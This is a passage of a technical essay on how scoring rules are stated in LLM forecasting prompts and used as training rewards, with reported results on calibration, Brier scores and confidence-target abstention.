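The prompts also differ in how much they reveal about other people's forecasts. Prophet Arena shows the model current market prices, so a model could match the market by copying them. *Forecast-Dojo* uses market prices to select events and forecast dates but leaves them out of the prompt. Seeing a good forecast probably affects the probabilities a model reports more than a sentence about scoring does.

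The form of the answer affects the score too, even if the model's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a model gives three candidates chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, and these chances are accurate. In *Forecast-Dojo*, it would report all three and have an expected Brier score of

1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.66

In OpenForesight, the model can report only the 40%. Its expected loss would be 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, because the score assigns the other two candidates a probability of zero. Neither number can be compared with the 0.103 on ForecastBench, where each question has two outcomes and the formula counts the error only once. The questions also differ in difficulty. Lu cites human crowd scores of 0.149 on one set of questions and 0.121 on another, and warns against comparing scores directly across sets.

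### What a benchmark should publish

Readers can judge the prompt's effect only if they can see the whole prompt, including any system message and the text the benchmark inserts around each question. If a leaderboard accepts outside entries, readers need to see the prompt for each entry, and a system that combines several models may have more than one.

The benchmark should also give the exact formula, including whether it sums over the outcomes, whether higher or lower scores are better, and how it treats extreme probabilities. The formula used to rank the models may not be suitable for the prompt. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduces the Brier Index, a rescaling of the Brier score meant to be easier to read. For a single forecast f and outcome o, the index is 100(1 − |f − o|), which is absolute loss on a reversed scale. Calculating the index from each model's average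 Brier score doesn't change the ranking, but a prompt that applied the index to each question would be stating an improper rule.

Benchmarks need to publish how they handle missing answers. *Forecast-Dojo* replaces unusable forecasts with a uniform distribution and flags models that needed this more than 5% of the time. In Lu's test, two DeepSeek models did not answer nine questions about relations between China and Taiwan. If a long statement of the scoring rule made a model more likely to break the answer format, the model's score could fall for reasons unrelated to its forecasts.

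The number of runs also matters, as does whether the evaluator averages the forecasts before scoring them. Lu scored the average of five predictions. In the clinical experiment, averaging five answers would have improved the Brier score at least as much as stating the rule appeared to. Forecasts could therefore score better on a benchmark that states its rule and averages answers than on one that does neither, even if stating the rule had no effect.

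The most useful addition would be the individual forecasts from repeated runs of the benchmark's prompt with and without the scoring passage. If removing the passage changed neither the average nor the individual forecasts by more than the normal variation between runs, readers could treat it as harmless for the models tested. If the forecasts did change by more than that, the benchmark could report both sets of scores once the events had resolved.

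## What the same rules do when used in training

Training a model on a Brier or log score has improved its forecasts far more than stating a rule did in the forecasting and clinical experiments. Training gives the model feedback on how its answers turned out, which a sentence in the prompt can't provide. Much of the improvement comes from learning how often the answer is "yes" in a particular set of questions. Training can also teach a model to respond to a confidence target in its prompt, though results have been mixed.

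### Text and feedback

A stated rule only adds text to the prompt, while a training program scores each answer against the known outcome and adjusts the model's parameters. Turtel and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes eight answers to each question, each with its own reasoning and forecast. The program subtracts the average score of the eight from each answer's score, then makes the answers that beat the average more likely and the others less likely.

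Training can correct a sincere mistake, which an incentive for honesty can't do. Suppose a model believes and reports 90% for events that happen 70% of the time. During training, it will sometimes answer 70% instead. When the event occurs, the 90% answers score better and training reinforces them. When it doesn't, they receive a Brier penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.49 for the 70% answers, and this gap is much larger than the one when the event occurs. Over many questions, the 70% answers score better on average, so training gradually moves the forecasts towards 70%.

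This works only if the model's answers vary. If all eight forecasts are the same, none scores above the average, so the program has nothing to reinforce. Training also corrects a mistaken belief and an exaggerated report in the same way, because the score depends only on the reported number and the outcome. An improvement from training is therefore not evidence that the untrained model was misreporting, or that stating the rule could have produced the same improvement.

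### Prompting, a base rate and training compared

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) compared trained and untrained models on the same biology questions. Each question gives a hypothesis, such as that a drug increases the activity of a gene in a cancer cell line, and the results of 2 to 16 other experiments. The model reports the probability that one further experiment, whose result it can't see, supports the hypothesis. The questions cover drug effects, genes that cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and traits. The researchers chose the questions so that half of the hypotheses in each field were supported. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

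Researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and named them Ibis0. Two write a probability, one after reasoning and one immediately, and the researchers trained both on the Brier score. For the third, they replaced the text output with a single numerical output and trained it on the log score. The prompts did not state a scoring rule.

The table gives results for 6,000 test questions. The calibration error is like the ECE, but smooths over nearby forecasts instead of sorting them into bins. For the last column, the researchers statistically recalibrated each model's forecasts using known outcomes from other questions in the same field.

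| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC-ROC | Brier score, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 | 0.206 |
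| Ibis0, numerical output | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but both had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. Igoe and colleagues describe the two scores as not significantly better than the constant forecast. This understates the problem, because the 95% intervals for both scores are entirely above 0.25.

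The untrained models' forecasts were too low on average. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, although a forecast of 10% for something with a 40% chance would usually count as overconfident. One likely cause is that the models had no information about how the researchers chose the questions. Only about 9% of the measurements in the original drug data show a significant effect, so a model familiar with such experiments would reasonably start from a low probability. The genetics questions come from a catalogue that records mostly positive findings, and both frontier models scored best on them. Opus 5's Brier score was 0.202 on genetics and 0.338 on drug effects. Qwen3 doesn't show this pattern, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

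A forecaster that assumes 10% of hypotheses are true, when half are, should multiply its odds by nine. A forecast of 10% would become 50%, and one of 25% would become 75%. A stated scoring rule can't prompt this correction because it contains no information about the questions.

Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from a probability of 50%, which supplied a base rate directly without mentioning scoring. The instruction modestly improved calibration but worsened discrimination. Multiplying every forecast's odds by the same number would have left the ranking of forecasts unchanged, so the models must have applied the instruction unevenly or changed how they used the evidence.

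Training improved the Brier score of Qwen3 without reasoning by 0.140, but the gap between the trained and untrained versions is only 0.040 after both are recalibrated. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore came from correcting the general level and spread of the forecasts. Recalibration also reduces the gap between Opus 5 and the trained Qwen3 from 0.084 to 0.008. Like training, recalibration needs known outcomes, so it is another way of using feedback.

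The rest of Qwen3's improvement came from better discrimination. An incentive for honesty could improve discrimination only if the model already had the relevant knowledge and was leaving it out of the probabilities it reported. Some of the test experiments, including 53% of those in genetics, had appeared as evidence in training questions. Removing them changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so memorization explains little of the gain.

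The models' improvement in ranking hypotheses didn't carry over to new fields. Igoe and colleagues trained the numerical version on two fields and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in Murphy's reliability term but almost none of the improvement in resolution. On genetics, its Brier score was 0.299, worse than always answering 50%. Even the gain in reliability may not reflect a general skill, because half of the hypotheses in every field were true, and a model could have learned that rate and applied it to the new field.

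Training also didn't stop the models from using a small set of round numbers. Every model that wrote its probability used fewer than 100 distinct values in 13,056 forecasts, and Igoe and colleagues say the untrained models used only a handful. Given one more experimental result, Ibis0 without reasoning repeated its previous probability 68% of the time, compared with 1% for the numerical version. Many of the added results were irrelevant, so an unchanged forecast was often reasonable. The coarser numbers may partly explain why the written forecasts discriminated less well, but the two versions were also trained with different rules.

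Brier training made the written probabilities more like beliefs in how they combined evidence. Igoe and colleagues showed the models a result supporting the hypothesis, an equally strong result against it, and then both together. The combined effect on the odds should be the product of the separate effects. Untrained Qwen3 without reasoning was typically off by a factor of 5.7, and Brier training reduced this to 1.2. GPT-5.6 Sol was off by a factor of only 1.06 without this training, while the numerical version of Ibis0 was off by 2.6 despite having the best Brier score.

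### Five rules with the same best report

The same report is best under every strictly proper rule, but training on different rules can still produce different forecasters. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, separately on each of five such rules. They used 7,076 questions about news events for training and 965 others for testing. About 28% of the events in the test set happened.

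Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score and two rules from the beta family. The spherical score is the probability given to what happened, divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the reported probability of the event. Like the Brier and log scores, the beta rules are mixtures of threshold decisions. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on thresholds around 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) on thresholds around 50%.

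| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | AUC-ROC | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Training on the Brier or log score improved the Brier score by about 0.021, with 95% intervals from about 0.012 to 0.031. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, the simple interval for the effect of a sentence stating the Brier rule excluded improvements greater than 0.008. The models and questions were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

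The rules train models differently because each step compares a few sampled forecasts, most of which are not the best possible forecast. If two answers give an event 5% and 20% and it happens, their log scores differ by 1.39 and their Brier scores by 0.26. If the answers had given it 45% and 60%, the differences would be 0.29 and 0.14. The log score therefore puts relatively more emphasis than the Brier score on correcting errors near the extremes. Beta(8,8) puts less emphasis there and gives low forecasts nearly the same score. This may be why it improved calibration so little on questions where most events didn't happen.

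Brier training's small advantage on the Brier score disappeared when Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and log training with three random seeds each. The average Brier score was 0.1662 after Brier training and 0.1651 after log training, and the average AUC-ROC was 0.740 for both. Log training remained better calibrated on average, with an ECE of 0.043 against 0.066, although one of its three runs had a worse ECE than the best Brier run.

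The models did differ in the kind of errors they made across the repeated runs. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the difference in Brier score into bias, information about the outcome, and random noise. Brier training produced more informative forecasts, and log training produced less noisy ones. Each advantage amounted to a little over 2% of the Brier score. Averaging several answers can remove some of the noise, so a user who does this might prefer the Brier-trained model, while someone who relies on a single answer might prefer the log-trained one.

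For both rules, the same kind of analysis attributes more than half of the improvement over the untrained model to reduced bias in the average forecast. As in the biology experiment, much of what the model learned was how high its probabilities should be on average for the questions it was answering.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Damani and colleagues train a model with a reward that gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the model's confidence in that answer. A reward for correctness alone gives a wrong answer the same score whether the model reports 90% confidence or 40%. With the Brier term, the two reports earn −0.81 and −0.16, so training favours the lower confidence even if none of the sampled answers is right. The OpenForesight prompt states an equivalent rule, so an experimenter could compare the effects of stating the rule and training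 on it.

*ConfTuner* scores the whole distribution over the confidence numbers the model might write, instead of only the number it does write. Its tokenised Brier score is

Σ π_k (k/100 − a)²

where π_k is the likelihood of writing the whole number k from 0 to 100, and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training can lower the expected score by moving the average report towards the answer's chance of being right or by making the reports less variable. The best distribution puts all its likelihood on the whole number closest to that chance, as a percentage. Reinforcement learning has to wait for the model to write a better number before it can reward it, whereas this method can raise the likelihood of a number that the model would almost never have written.

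### Training a model to follow a stated target

A model trained on a scoring rule may still ignore a rule stated in its prompt. Untrained models often ignore the size of a stated penalty, and researchers have tested whether training can change this. In Explicit Risk Thresholding, the prompt states a confidence target that varies at random from question to question, and the reward uses the points that Kalai and colleagues proposed for such targets. Its developers found that the trained model made errors at about the same rate whatever the target, and they attributed this to the difficulty of learning from many targets at once.

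He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, reproduced the failure and traced it to a step in the training calculation. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers are wrong and the other four abstain. At a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the rewards lie 0.5 below and above the average. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the rewards lie 4.5 below and above the average. The standard deviation is 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so the division gives −1 and +1 both times.

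The larger penalty therefore has no effect on the training signal in such a group. It affects the signal only if a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He and colleagues found that these groups were rare and became rarer during training. The same division would also remove the difference between Brier and log training in any group with only two distinct forecasts. Turtel and colleagues left out the division to preserve the scale of each rule.

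He et al. removed the division too, but the large penalties at high targets could then dominate training. They solved this by gradually shrinking the rewards at high targets, until a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t. This scaling doesn't change when the model should answer.

Qwen3-4B-Base was trained this way on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. The model trained with the earlier method barely responded to the target.

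This is good evidence that training can make a model use a number in its prompt, but the model missed the highest target, which was for at least 90% of its answers to be right. It may have overestimated its accuracy, particularly on benchmarks unlike its training questions, or learned the threshold only approximately.

A smaller experiment was less successful. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% in the prompt and tested it at 65% and 85%. They used the final version of He and colleagues' reward. As a control, they trained another copy on the same prompts but always calculated its reward with a threshold of 75%, so the number in the prompt did not affect its reward. Over three training runs, neither matching the reward to the stated threshold nor the other changes they tried gave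 consistent gains. They used only 504 training questions, so the model may have had too little feedback to learn from.

Terven and colleagues had more success when a separate step applied the threshold. They used the log score to train an add-on to the model to estimate the probability that a proposed answer was right. The system showed the answer only if this estimate was above the threshold. Compared with applying the same thresholds to the untrained model's recalibrated P(True), this raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, the trained estimates again did better than the untrained ones but scored lower than abstaining every time.

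Neither group trained a model to respond to a stated Brier or log rule. This would be harder to teach than responding to a stated confidence target, which changes the best action, so a model that ignores it loses points. If a developer always stated the Brier rule and rewarded the Brier score, the model could learn to forecast well while ignoring the statement, because the same forecasts would score best without it. Alternating between the Brier and log rules would give the model little more reason to use the statement, since the same report is best under both.

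To give the model a strong reason to use the stated rule, the developer would have to include a rule, such as absolute loss, whose best report differs from the probability the model actually holds. Training with both absolute loss and the Brier score could make the model responsive to the rule in its prompt, but would also teach it to exaggerate whenever the stated rule was improper.
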